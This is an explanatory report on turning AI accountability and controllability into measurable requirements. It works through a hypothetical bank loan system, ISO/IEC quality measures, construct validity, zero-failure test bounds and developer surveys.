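# Measuring the Accountability and Controllability of AI Systems as Non-Functional Requirements

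## What it takes to turn a quality into a testable requirement

A functional requirement defines what a system must do, such as accept an application form, compute an interest rate or send a letter. A non-functional requirement, also called a quality requirement, defines how well it must do this, for example how quickly, securely or reliably. Both kinds go into specifications and contracts, and a tester later checks the finished system against them.

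Buyers, regulators and standards bodies ask for accountability and controllability in artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Roughly, accountability means that someone can establish who or what did something and make somebody answer for it. Controllability means that people can step in and change what the system is doing. Both words also have stricter meanings, which conflict, and this is much of what makes the two qualities hard to measure.

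The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish a family of standards on software quality. The family's AI branch, *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), is a draft that went to a vote in December 2025. It treats trustworthiness partly as a set of non-functional requirements and lists accountability and "user controllability" as product qualities, but turning these qualities into tests still takes much more work.

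### The loan system

A hypothetical bank uses an AI system to handle personal loan applications. When a customer applies online, a statistical model, which engineers trained on the bank's past loans, estimates the chance that the customer will repay. If the loan is small and the estimated chance is high, the system approves the loan and the money goes out without anyone at the bank reviewing the application. A clerk decides every other application. A supervisor can switch off automatic approval, after which clerks decide all applications.

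The bank's purchasing department writes two sentences into the contract with the supplier:

- The loan system shall be accountable.
- The loan system shall be controllable.

Part of the problem is that nobody would object to either sentence. Suppose the bank later complains that the system is not accountable, and both sides call in a tester. She does not know whose actions to examine, what counts as a failure, or how many failures the contract allows. The supplier points to a log file, the bank points to a customer who never got an explanation, and each is right under its own reading of "accountable".

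Maalej, Pham and Chazette (2023), in *Tailoring Requirements Engineering for Responsible AI*, discuss the same defect in the sentence "the system should be usable". They propose replacing it with something measurable, such as a time limit for a given task, a number of interactions, or a satisfaction score for a particular use. They also warn about the common request that a classifier be as accurate as possible, which may suit a research competition but gives a supplier no threshold to meet.

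### From a property to a threshold

ISO and IEC have a general method for turning a quality into a number. The current version, *Measurement of product quality* (2026), is a January 2026 draft that may still change. The method is easiest to follow for a simple quality, such as how correctly the loan system separates applications it may approve itself from those that should go to a clerk.

1. The *property to quantify* is a feature of the product that a measurement can get hold of. Here it is the correctness of the sorting.
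2. A *measurement method*, meaning a fixed sequence of operations, turns the property into counts or durations, which the draft calls *quality measure elements*. The tester feeds in 200 test applications for which the bank has written down the right answer, and finds 6 in the wrong pile. That gives her two elements, A = 6 and B = 200.
3. A *measurement function* combines the elements. For this kind of accuracy the draft has X = 1 − A/B.
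4. The result is the *quality measure*, here X = 0.97. Most measures in the draft run from 0 to 1, and closer to 1 is better.
5. A *threshold* turns the measure into a verdict. If the contract demands 0.95 the system passes, and if it demands 0.99 the system fails.

The draft's accountability measures take the same form. The main one is the share of user activities requiring logging that are actually logged.

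The threshold has to come from outside the standard. ISO/IEC do not give acceptable ranges because, they say, these depend on the kind of product, the integrity level it needs and the wishes of its users. Buyer and supplier may agree on a target value, or developers and testers may set one. This is reasonable, since an error rate that is acceptable for a photo album would be unacceptable for a bank. But it means that a supplier who truthfully reports having measured a quality by the standard has not yet claimed that the system is good enough.

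Maalej and colleagues suggest using graded levels when the parties cannot agree on an exact value. A contract might require precision at level 8 (80 to 89.9%) in the first release and level 9 (above 90%) in the next, much as energy labels grade refrigerators. They leave the question of which levels are sensible for each quality open for researchers and standards bodies, but the standards bodies leave it to the user.

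The parties also have some freedom in setting the denominator, B, though this is less visible. ISO/IEC note that B generally comes from the requirements. For instance, the draft measures functional completeness, X, as one minus the share of specified functions that are missing. If a specification lists 20 functions and the product lacks one, X is 0.95. If the parties remove the missing function from the specification, X rises to 1 even though the product hasn't changed. A high score therefore means little unless the reader knows what the specification includes.

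### What accountability can mean

The ISO/IEC measurement draft defines accountability as the capability of a product to let people trace an entity's actions uniquely to that entity, which may be a person or a program. For example, if a bank issued a bad loan at 14:05, it would need an audit trail to find out whether the model or a clerk approved it. An audit trail is a stored record that lets someone establish who or what did something, and when. Even a log of every action doesn't make the actions uniquely traceable if two clerks share a password, because the bank can't tell which clerk took them.

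Lawyers and political theorists define accountability differently, and most recent writing on algorithms follows the political scientist Mark Bovens. As *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) presents his definition, an actor is accountable when it has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself to a *forum*, to face the forum's questions and judgments, and possibly to suffer sanctions. The forum can be a single person, an organization or the general public. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) breaks the definition into seven conditions, from a relationship between actor and forum to possible consequences for the actor. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a separate third party, so that people harmed by an algorithm have some way to seek redress.

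If accountability is a relationship of this kind, the bank's contract is flawed before anything is measured, because it makes software accountable, and software can't owe anyone an explanation or be affected by sanctions. A better sentence would require the bank to explain any decision of the loan system to the customer or the financial regulator, and the supplier to provide whatever the bank needs to do so.

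A tester also has to know which definition of the accountability relationship she is testing. Bovens expects the actor to keep the forum informed regularly, so she checks whether the reports arrived on schedule. A rival definition by Lindberg, which *Designing Accountable Systems* compares with Bovens's, lets the principal demand an account at any time, so she sends an unannounced request and times the answer.

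*Accountability Capture* (2025) points out that any form of record-keeping can support accountability in Bovens's sense, provided the records help someone give an account to a forum. A traceability score doesn't show whether that condition is met, because a bank could get full marks for a perfect audit trail while refusing to answer any questions about it.

Literature surveys do not settle how to define accountability. In *Being Accountable is Smart*, Volkova, Anapyanova and colleagues (2024) collected 24 articles on accountability, some of them about power grids, and sorted them by the dimensions they mention. Responsibility appears in 14, explainability in 9, answerability in 5, traceability in 3 and punishment in 2. They then offer what they call a quantifiable definition for AI services in the grid, which requires clear roles, records over the whole life cycle and monitoring in operation,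 but contains no formula. The ISO/IEC AI draft puts accountability under security, next to authenticity, but also mentions it under the mitigation of societal and ethical risks.

### What controllability can mean

Standards writers usually take controllability to mean that a system has facilities for intervention. ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines a *controller* as an authorized human or other external agent that exercises control. A *control point* is a part of the system's interface where a controller can exercise control, such as a switch or a software function. The specification also sets conditions for a *transfer of control*, which is the handover of control points from one controller to another. In the bank, the supervisor is a controller and the switch for automatic approval is a control point.

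The AI draft adds timeliness to user controllability, which it defines as the degree to which a user can intervene appropriately and in good time. It also defines "intervenability", which it classifies under security, as the degree to which an operator can intervene soon enough to prevent harm. Neither definition sets a numerical time limit.

Car safety engineers use "controllability" to mean whether an ordinary driver, surprised by a fault, can still avoid an accident. The bank's equivalent of that driver is a supervisor with six other things on her screen. Even if the switch works, it does not help if she notices a run of bad approvals only after the money has gone.

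In control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, controllability describes which states or outputs the inputs can reach. Suppose a clerk wants the system to offer a customer half the sum. If no combination of settings produces a partial offer, even an alert clerk with a good switch cannot get that output.

These are separate properties of the same product. The loan system could have a switch that works perfectly, a supervisor who never reaches it in time, and no way to make a partial offer. If each side chose its definition after the fact, the supplier could call the system controllable and the bank could call it uncontrollable.

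### How each quality needs the other

*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher et al., 2024) defines accountability as knowing who is responsible for an AI system's decisions and having mechanisms to interfere with negative consequences. Accountability therefore includes part of controllability. A regulator who finds that a bank's system approved loans wrongly will want the approvals to stop, and a bank with no working way to switch the system off could explain the errors but not correct them. It also seems unfair to make a supervisor answer for payouts she had no way to prevent.

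Control in turn depends on records. ISO/IEC adopt an engineering definition in which controlling a system means comparing its output with the expected output and acting on the difference. A supervisor who has no record of what the system has approved cannot make that comparison.

Accountability and controllability overlap most directly when control is handed over. If the supervisor takes over at 14:05 but the log keeps listing approvals under the model's name, the audit trail misattributes every loan approved after that. The tester will probably use the same log to check whether pressing the switch really stopped the payouts, so any gap in it also makes her measure of control less reliable.

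### Kinds of scale

How much arithmetic such measurements allow depends on their scale. A yes/no scale records whether something is present, such as a stop switch in the loan system, but not to what degree. One can still count the yeses across many systems or trials.

An ordinal scale puts things in order without fixing the distance between them. ISO/IEC suggest one for safety risk in a draft, running from 1 (no safety risk) through 4 (significant) to 7 (extreme harm that nobody can avoid). A 6 is worse than a 3, but not necessarily twice as bad. The draft still allows users to compute a mean level of risk, and it multiplies impact ratings by likelihood ratings. This is common practice and can help set priorities, but the resulting decimals look more exact than they are. Relabeling the top step from 7 to 20 would keep the order intact, yet it could change which of two systems has the worse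 average.

A ratio scale has a true zero and equal steps, so one value can be described as twice another. Counts, durations and shares are measured on ratio scales. For example, a stop that takes ten seconds takes twice as long as one that takes five. A requirement on a ratio scale can specify how much better the next release must be, while one on an ordinal scale can only specify a higher step.

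### Whether the measure captures the quality

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought into computer science the standard social-science distinction between a construct and its operationalization. A *construct* is an abstraction that can't be observed directly, such as socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness. An *operationalization* is what researchers measure in its place, such as income or the change in pupils' test scores. Every operationalization rests on assumptions, and Jacobs and Wallach argue that many harms blamed on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and its operationalization.

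They begin with the example of measuring a person's height. If h is the true height, the n-th measurement is ĥₙ = h + εₙ, where εₙ is the error. With a decent ruler, the errors scatter around zero, and the average of many measurements approaches h. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. Averaging more profiles does not remove this error, because the overstatements do not cancel out.

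Random error reduces a measure's *reliability*, which is whether it gives the same result when someone repeats it, while systematic error reduces its *validity*. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines language models that grade other models' answers, makes this distinction. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), on the evaluation of AI agents, also covers agreement between raters, meaning that two testers with the same evidence should reach the same score. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the quality it is named after.

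A measure can be reliable and still not measure what it is meant to. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, a British benefits system that added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month. Someone who received £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result. Both payments were real and a second calculation would have given the same total, but that total was not the monthly wage. A loan system that reads bank statements could overstate a customer's income in the same way, which would work in the customer's favour.

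Researchers test construct validity from several sides. Suppose the bank measures the loan system's accountability by how complete its log is.

- *Content validity* asks whether the measure covers the whole construct or only the part that is easy to count. Log completeness leaves out explanations and sanctions.
- *Convergent validity* asks whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing. Do systems with complete logs also do well when an outside auditor tries to reconstruct fifty decisions?
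- *Discriminant validity* asks whether it stays independent of things it should not track, such as the sheer volume of data the bank stores.
- *Predictive validity* asks whether it foretells something that matters. After a complaint, does a bank with a high score find the responsible person more often?

Some disagreements remain after all of these checks. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an "essentially contested" construct. People hold different theories of what it is, so their disagreements over formulas are really about values. Accountability seems similar. A better formula for traceability will not, and should not, satisfy someone who wanted answers from the bank.

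Later work on AI evaluation has made this more systematic. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) summarizes a four-stage scheme by Wallach and colleagues (2025): a loose background concept, a systematized concept, a measurement instrument, and the measurements. The ISO/IEC chain covers the last two well. The standards bodies move from the background concept to the systematized one earlier, when they define accountability as unique traceability, and anyone who uses the formula inherits their choice.

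Evidence from benchmarks, the standard test sets for AI models, suggests that evaluators often neglect validity. *The Benchmark Trap* cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks and concludes that many are largely useless and misleading. That verdict may be too sweeping, since a benchmark with weak evidence of validity could still be measuring the right thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues more carefully that cleaning up errors makes a benchmark more reliable, but users want a reliable estimate of the capability it is meant to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the convergent and discriminant checks to 56 benchmarks, including safety benchmarks. Someone with enough systems to compare could run the same checks on competing measures of controllability.

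### How much a clean test record proves

Some failures should never happen, such as a payout after the supervisor has pressed the switch. The obvious test is to press the switch many times and look for payouts. If none occur, the tester wants to know what that shows.

Let p be the chance that a single trial fails. Assume that p is the same in every trial and that the trials do not influence one another. One trial then passes with probability 1 − p, and n trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance follows from

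(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A tester who sees no failures in n trials can state with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. For n = 300 the bound is 0.99%, so 300 clean trials support the claim that the rate is below about 1%, but not that the system never fails. The bound is approximately 3/n, so 30 clean trials give roughly 10% and 3,000 give 0.1%. A tester who wants to allow one failure and still claim "below 1%" needs 473 trials.

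Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to safety tests of AI models and credits the underlying bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, defends clean results against people who dismiss them. If a harm occurs in 1% of cases, a test of 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of missing it, and AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520. Clean results are weaker evidence about rarer harms. 520 clean answers are 0.77 times as probable if the harm rate is 0.1% as they are if it is 0.05%, and a ratio of 1 would be no evidence. For any two possible harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials cannot halve the odds that the system has the higher rate rather than the lower.

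Whether "below about 1%" is good enough depends on how often the event occurs. It may well be good enough for a switch that the supervisor uses twice a year. But if the system approves a million loans a year and fails to record 1% of them, the bank cannot trace 10,000 loans.

The assumptions need more scrutiny than the arithmetic. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) treats assuming an equal chance of failure in every run as the simple approach, and also considers the possibility that developers have already tuned the system to pass. Kaur adds that the test cases must resemble real use, and that success must reflect a general property of the system rather than familiarity with the test. If a supervisor who knows about the drill presses the switch 300 times on one quiet afternoon, the result is closer to one trial than to 300, but the formula still gives a bound of 0.99%. Thirty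 unannounced drills on thirty different days would probably teach the bank more, even though their bound is ten times as loose.

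## What developers report about measuring these qualities

Somebody has to decide that stopping is worth measuring before a tester presses the stop switch 300 times. In *Non-functional requirements for machine learning*, Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2023) asked developers how they make such decisions. The researchers work at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. They study machine learning, the kind of AI in which a system learns its task from data, as the loan system learned from the bank's past loans.

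The researchers started with ten half-hour video interviews between December 2020 and February 2021. The interviewees had 3 to 28 years of experience, in fields such as medicine, cloud software, security and cars, and six were based in Sweden. Some didn't know the term "non-functional requirement", so the researchers showed them an older hierarchy of software qualities to explain it.

A survey followed from September 2021 to April 2022. Forty-two people answered at least part of it, and the researchers analyzed 25 to 30 responses per question. Half of the analyzed responses came from Sweden, and 14 came from people who gave their role as researcher. The group was small and fairly academic, and it answered before AI agents came into wide use, so its answers are mostly about models that predict or classify.

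### Where accountability and controllability stood

The interviewees brought up 38 qualities, and the researchers put 25 of them into the survey. Neither accountability nor controllability is among the 25, so the survey did not measure how important developers think they are. Both are also missing from the 35 qualities for which the group published definitions, even though one interviewee led a team whose task was to make machine learning "explainable and accountable". The older hierarchy may have influenced some answers, as Habibullah and colleagues concede, or developers may regard accountability as the legal department's job.

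Respondents rated each quality from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). These are the average ratings of the five highest-rated qualities, followed by three that bear on accountability:

| Quality | Industry | Academia | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 4.67 | 4.17 | 4.38 |
| Accuracy | 4.67 | 4.25 | 4.13 |
| Integrity | 4.56 | 4.08 | 3.88 |
| Traceability | 4.00 | 3.67 | 4.50 |
| Security | 4.00 | 3.83 | 4.25 |
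| Justifiability | 3.89 | 3.17 | 4.13 |
| Transparency | 3.22 | 3.33 | 4.38 |
| Explainability | 3.33 | 3.33 | 4.13 |

The survey defined traceability, which ranks fourth overall and seems closest to accountability, as the ability to trace work items across the development lifecycle. In the loan system, that would mean following a rule about the maximum loan from the contract to the code and on to the test. The bank could not use it to find out whether the model or a clerk approved a loan at 14:05. The ranking is also fragile. Only eight people described themselves as working in both academia and industry, and if one of them had rated traceability one step lower, it would have ranked below security.

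Justifiability, transparency and explainability are closer to accountability in Bovens's sense, since a bank that can't work out why its system refused a customer will struggle to explain the refusal to anyone. Four people in industry rated transparency highly, while three gave it low importance or none.

Nothing on the list is closely related to controllability. Adaptability, for instance, means that a system works well in different but related contexts, which doesn't involve human intervention.

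The research literature also had gaps. Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2022), in *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, searched Scopus, a large database of academic papers, for work on each of the 35 qualities. For some qualities, they read a sample of titles and abstracts to estimate how many results were relevant. They estimated about 749 relevant papers on transparency but only 21 on traceability, because just 10 of the 100 traceability papers they sampled treated traceability as a requirement on a machine learning system.

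Three colleagues who shared a list of definitions judged which papers were relevant to each quality. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.61 for traceability, 0.22 for explainability and −0.03 for ethics. Since they agreed no better than chance on which papers were about ethics, a buyer and a supplier seem unlikely to agree on whether a product is ethical.

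### Who measures, and what gets in the way

All ten interviewees told Habibullah and colleagues that they measure non-functional requirements or need to. Habibullah and colleagues later write that all ten do measure them, which is a stronger claim than the answers support. One team manager thought that measuring their model would take custom software, and added, "But we did not do it." A safety expert at a vehicle company knew of no measure of safety for machine learning. The survey had no question about this, so the study gives no count of developers who measure these requirements.

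Developers who did measure these qualities computed standard scores for accuracy, timed responses, and interviewed users about usability. One interviewee said that usability, adaptability and flexibility cannot be quantified. That seems too pessimistic, at least for usability, which Maalej and colleagues quantify by choosing a task and a time limit. The interviewee may have doubted that such a number captures usability, which is a question of construct validity.

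The survey asked about obstacles that had come up in the interviews:

- 19 of 25 respondents agreed that missing baselines make measurement harder, 12 of them strongly.
- 20 of 26 saw a lack of awareness among customers as a challenge, and 16 of 26 saw one among engineers.
- 18 of 27 agreed that uncertainty is a challenge in identifying, defining and measuring these requirements.
- 22 of 26 agreed that measuring one quality can depend on requirements for another.

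Each question stated that something was a challenge and asked whether the respondent agreed, which tends to increase agreement. The result on baselines is still believable because so many respondents agreed strongly. A baseline is a value to compare a new measurement with. If a supplier reports that the loan system stops in 1.8 seconds on average, the bank can't tell whether this is good unless it knows how quickly other systems stop. ISO/IEC leave the parties to set their own thresholds, which is also hard to do without a baseline.

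Another obstacle is that developers disagreed about which part of a system to measure. Six of the ten interviewees measured the model, four the whole system and three the data, with some naming more than one. In the survey, 21 of 29 respondents said they define their requirements for the whole system. The choice matters for accountability and controllability because the features that support them can be outside the model. In the loan system, the model only estimates the chance that a customer will repay, so a team that tests only the model leaves the log, the stop switch and the clerk's screen untested.

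An interviewee who worked on requirements tools worried that keeping a complete log of a machine learning system's behavior would be "really tricky", because such a system can behave differently depending on its training. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to reproduce a decision or predict the next one. But ordinary software can record that the model approved a loan, and when, and can block a payout. These parts of accountability and controllability may be easier to measure than fairness.

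### A procedure for writing the requirements

Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2024), in *A Framework for Managing Quality Requirements for Machine Learning-Based Software Systems*, propose a five-step procedure in response to these difficulties. Applied to the loan system, it would go roughly like this:

1. The team selects the qualities that matter and ranks them. It can start from the group's earlier list, but would have to add accountability and controllability itself.
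2. It defines each quality for this particular system and decides which parts the definition covers, such as the training data, the model, its results or the whole system. The bank would define controllability for the whole system.
3. It looks for conflicts between qualities. Giving twenty employees access to the stop switch makes a quick stop more likely, but also makes misuse easier.
4. It draws up a catalogue of measures, with a formula for each quality and each part of the system.
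5. It fills in a template for every individual requirement. The twelve fields include the measure, the target value, the reason for the requirement and the person responsible for it.

The template would have prevented much of the quarrel over "The loan system shall be controllable", because an empty target field is hard to overlook. A completed form can still contain a poor requirement, though. The researchers' own example is a model that detects lane markings for a self-driving car, with a target F-score of 99.99999%. The F-score combines precision P, the share of reported markings that are real, with recall R, the share of real markings that the model reports:

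F = 2PR / (P + R)

The target allows about two errors for every ten million correct detections. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 15 million error-free detections to support the target with 95% confidence. The target is only an illustration, but a real contract could easily contain one like it.

The example catalogue also mistakenly calls for improvements if the mean time between failures rises above the threshold, rather than if it falls below. A supplier held to this wording would be in breach if its system were more reliable than the threshold requires. A requirement has to specify which direction is better, even where this seems obvious.

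In September and October 2023, Habibullah and colleagues presented the procedure to five practitioners in four interviews and asked for their opinions. Three of the practitioners were from the car industry. All five thought the procedure could be useful, and nobody wanted to drop a step. Three found it difficult and time-consuming to fill in the template for every requirement. Two asked for an extensive catalogue of the most common measures and targets, which is close to asking for the baselines that the survey respondents lacked. These first reactions are encouraging, but the practitioners were judging a presentation, so the interviews don't show whether a team that used the procedure would write better requirements.

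Habibullah's doctoral thesis, *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), still lists further evaluation of the procedure as future work, but it adds new measures for one quality, maintainability. These assess modularity, or how cleanly a system divides into parts. Older measures count the connections between pieces of code. The new ones also count connections to datasets, models and machine learning libraries, so they can reflect the dependence when a developer can't replace a data file without breaking the loan model. Habibullah tried both sets of measures on ten open-source projects.

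Addressing one aspect of maintainability took a whole study, even though there were established measures to adapt. Accountability and controllability would need at least as much work.

### Function or quality?

Sources disagree on whether accountability and controllability are non-functional requirements. In a 2022 roadmap for responsible AI, Lu and colleagues treat accountability and human control as governance matters, which developers address through functional requirements. The ISO/IEC draft on quality models for AI lists both as product qualities.

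The usual definitions don't settle whether a stop switch is a functional or non-functional requirement. Habibullah describes functional requirements as the tasks, functions or operations that a system must perform, and a stop switch is clearly a function. But a common definition of a non-functional requirement is an attribute of a system or a constraint on it, so a legal rule that a person must be able to halt automatic approvals might count as non-functional because it is a constraint. Habibullah's narrower definition excludes constraints, so the rule wouldn't qualify on that basis.

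Lu and colleagues' approach would put a requirement such as "The loan system has a stop function" in the bank's contract. To verify this, a tester presses the switch and checks whether automatic approvals stop. She may repeat the check after a software update, but the answer is always yes or no.

The other approach sets a measurable threshold, such as "The loan system stops within two seconds in 99% of trials." Testing this requires a clock, a definition of stopping and many trials. Suppose the system approves a million loans a year, spread evenly, or about two a minute. If its stop switch takes ten minutes to work, about 19 more loans go out. The system would still pass a test that only checks whether a stop function exists, but it would fail the two-second test.

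The second sentence still leaves questions open. The parties have to agree on whether a loan that the system approved before the switch was pressed, but paid out afterwards, counts as a failure. They also have to agree on whether 99% refers to the success rate observed in testing or the true success rate. If the switch works in 297 of 300 trials, the observed rate is exactly 99%, but the true rate could be as low as about 97.4% at 95% confidence. A stop after three seconds also counts the same as no stop at all, so the bank would probably want a second, longer time limit that the system must never exceed.

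A sensible contract would contain both sentences, with the functional one first, because the switch must exist before anyone can time it. A software architect in Habibullah and colleagues' survey complained that "engineers care for function (unluckily) not for quality". If that is right, Lu and colleagues' approach is also more practical, because engineers are more likely to implement a stop function on the feature list than a controllability score in an appendix. But a team that closes the item once the switch exists will not notice when a later release slows the switch down.

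Accountability similarly divides into a function that keeps a log and a measure of how much the log captures. It also includes the bank's duty to answer the customer, which is neither a function nor a quality of the software. Lu and colleagues' view of accountability as governance is most convincing for this duty, and a catalogue of metrics from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, also treats accountability as governance.

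## Accountability as the share of actions recorded

A bank can use a measure from the standards to find out how much its log captures. The January 2026 draft of ISO/IEC 25023, a measurement standard, includes three measures of accountability, each of the form X = A/B. They are part of a recommended baseline, and anyone who drops or changes one has to justify it.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
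| User audit trail completeness | User accesses or activities that appear in the logs | User accesses or activities that must appear in the logs |
| Audit log retention | Types of log that stay in stable storage for the specified period | Types of log that must stay there for that period |
| Mechanism for audit log | Mechanisms for secure, stable retention that the product has | Mechanisms that it must have |

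*Stable storage* completes each write fully or not at all, and it survives some power cuts and hardware faults, usually because it keeps copies on separate disks.

The edition in force is *Measurement of system and software product quality* (2016), which ISO and IEC have marked for revision. Its two accountability measures are user audit trail completeness and system log retention, as Karnouskos, Sinha and colleagues explain in *The Applicability of ISO/IEC 25023 Measures to the Integration of Agents* (2018). The draft keeps the name of the first, renames the second and adds a third.

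### How long the log lasts

The draft defines its retention measure in contradictory ways. The description makes it the percentage of the required period for which the log is kept, but the formula calculates the share of required log types that meet the retention requirement. According to a note, the measure ranges from zero to infinity and values above 1 are usually better, but the formula can't produce a value above 1.

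Suppose the bank wants five types of log kept for twelve months. The system keeps four of them for the full period and deletes the payout log after eleven months. The formula gives 4/5 = 0.8, and would give the same result if the system deleted the payout log after one day. On average, the logs are kept for (4 + 11/12)/5 = 0.98 of the required period. A supplier who promised 0.95 would therefore break the contract if it used the formula, but meet it if it used the average.

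The description and the note would both fit a ratio of two durations, so perhaps somebody replaced the formula without updating them. But a ratio of durations would give a score of 2 to a bank that keeps customers' data for twice the required period, which the customers may see as a breach of privacy. With either formula, a tester can't wait a year before the bank accepts the product, so she will have to inspect the deletion settings instead.

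The third measure covers what the system does when storage runs out. The draft's examples are warning the administrators, deleting entries that have passed their retention period, and halting the product. If the contract requires all three and the system has two, X is 0.67, whichever one is missing. But a loan system that sends no warning is a nuisance, while one that doesn't halt will go on approving loans without recording them. Tampere University's course material on security treats the choice of whether to halt as a trade-off between availability and accountability, which the owner should settle in advance. A bank might decide to halt automatic approvals and let the clerks carry on.

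### The self-chosen denominator

The first measure is the important one. Take one week at the bank. The contract requires the system to log user events, such as opening a customer's file, deciding an application or switching off automatic approval. Clerks and supervisors produce 10,000 such events, and the tester finds 9,940 of them in the log:

X = 9,940 / 10,000 = 0.994

In the same week, the loan system approves about 20,000 loans by itself and sends a payment order for each, which adds 40,000 actions. The specification left these out because the measure is about *user* activities and nobody thought of the model as a user. If the log contains none of them, it covers 9,940 of 50,000 events, or 19.9%.

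With N for the number of all events, the two figures are related as follows:

A/N = (A/B) × (B/N) = 0.994 × 0.2 = 0.199

The contract sets a threshold for A/B but not for B/N, so shortening the list can raise the score, as with functional completeness. If all 60 missing events are failed logins and the parties remove them from the list, X rises to 1 and the bank is entitled to fewer records than before.

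ISO and IEC define accountability for the actions of any entity, which can be a program, so the measure is narrower than the definition. Karnouskos and colleagues found a similar problem in factories where software agents direct machines. They rated how well each measure of the 2016 edition suits such systems, on a scale from "very poor" to "very good". They rated user audit trail completeness "neutral" and system log retention "very good", reasoning that other interfaces can log users, while system logs matter more and are harder to keep when many agents are at work. The ratings are the judgments of five experts, who ran no tests, but the reasoning also applies to the bank.

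The 2016 edition also has a maintainability measure called system log completeness, the share of required logs that the system records. The bank could use it to cover the model's actions, but somebody would still have to decide which logs are required. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security leaves the choice of event types to each organization and advises choosing those significant for security and privacy. Its examples include password changes, failed logons and the viewing of personal information. A bank that copied them could easily end up with a list without automatic approvals.

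A requirement to log everything can't be measured until it defines what counts as an event. Scoring one application could be one event, or 300 if every data field that the model reads counts separately. There can also be good reasons to keep the list of logged events short. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that detailed logs may expose private records and workers' actions to people who have no need to see them, and calls for the minimum evidence that a dispute requires.

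A better remedy is to take the denominator from a record that the supplier doesn't control. The bank's payment ledger records every payout, so the tester can draw payments from it and look for the matching approvals in the log. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) makes a similar suggestion for a cleaning robot that may have knocked over a vase. The robot's own log holds the kinds of event that its designers foresaw, such as a collision at a certain time, but an outside observation system will often record others.

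### Counting the records

The numerator, A, should include only events on the list of required ones. Read literally, its definition covers every user activity in the logs, required or not. If the loan system also records 2,000 page views that aren't on the list, a tester who counts them gets 11,940/10,000 = 1.19, which hides the 60 required events missing from the logs.

False entries would also raise A. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* requires logs to be complete, tamper-proof and sound, meaning that the recorded facts happened. The ISO/IEC formula covers only completeness.

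The share of actions recorded also gives every event the same weight. If the supervisor switches off automatic approval once during the week and the log misses it, the score falls by only 0.0001, even though that entry may be the most important one after an accident. The contract could set a separate threshold for each type of event and require a full record of the rare ones.

### Tracing an action to one entity

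Under the ISO/IEC definition, a record must lead to one entity, but the formula tests only whether the record exists. Suppose 1,500 of the 9,940 logged events come from an account that two clerks share. X stays at 0.994, but the bank can attribute only 8,440 events to a particular person, or 84.4% of the events it was required to log. The draft lets users define their own measures, so the bank could add one for attribution. A tester would stage 200 actions, knowing who performed each one, then give a colleague only the log and count how many actions the colleague attributes to the right person.

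This works for single actions, but a loan approval usually results from several. For example, a clerk corrects the customer's income at 13:50, and another company's service reads the customer's bank statements. At 14:05 a model trained by the supplier estimates a 96% chance of repayment. The system approves the loan because the bank's risk department lowered the minimum from 97% to 95% the week before. The supervisor could have switched off automatic approval but didn't.

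The log entry "approved by model, 14:05" is accurate and names one entity, but it is nearly useless to someone who wants to know why the money went out. To explain that, the log needs a separate entry for each contribution, with its author, and a shared identifier that links the entries, such as the application number. It also needs the model version and the limit in force at the time.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) states the condition more precisely. An auditor must be able to determine from the log alone whether the system complied with each relevant policy, such as "no automatic loan above the maximum sum", and must be able to recover the chain of responsibility behind each violation. A system can record many events and still fail because the entries lack a field that a policy depends on. If the loan system logs the approval but not the sum, an auditor cannot check whether the loan exceeded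 the maximum. This seems a better requirement than a completeness score, because the necessary records follow from the questions people will ask. The parties can still choose a short list of policies, but a missing policy is easier to notice than a missing event type.

Even a well-linked log shows the order of events but not what caused them. To find out whether the system would have refused the loan without the clerk's correction, someone has to run the same model again with the old income, so the bank must have stored both the model and the inputs. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) argues that financial institutions' record-keeping was not designed to answer such questions, and that European law doesn't help much because it treats a chain of services and a model as one system with one provider.

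### Early adaptations to AI

The ISO model predates the wide use of machine learning, and researchers soon tried to update it. In *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kuwajima and Ishikawa (2019) reviewed the measures in SQuaRE, the family of standards the model belongs to, to find those that don't work for AI systems. Many of the measures count successes, such as the number of specified functions that work, but a learned model has no such list. A pedestrian detector, for example, has one large, loosely defined function, and it can succeed at a task on one occasion and fail at the same task on another. Kuwajima and Ishikawa proposed splitting the test data into meaningful parts, such as types of pedestrian and kinds of weather, then evaluating the system on each part and stating the uncertainty.

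Kuwajima and Ishikawa also compared the ISO model with ethics guidelines that an expert group had written for the European Commission. The guidelines call for accountability, and the ISO model already had a quality of that name under security. They nonetheless put the guidelines' accountability at a "meta-level", above the individual qualities. They take this to mean that evaluators can produce the evidence behind their results for all the other qualities. This would help at the bank, because a supplier who reports 0.994 would have to show which list of events the tester used and who drew it up.

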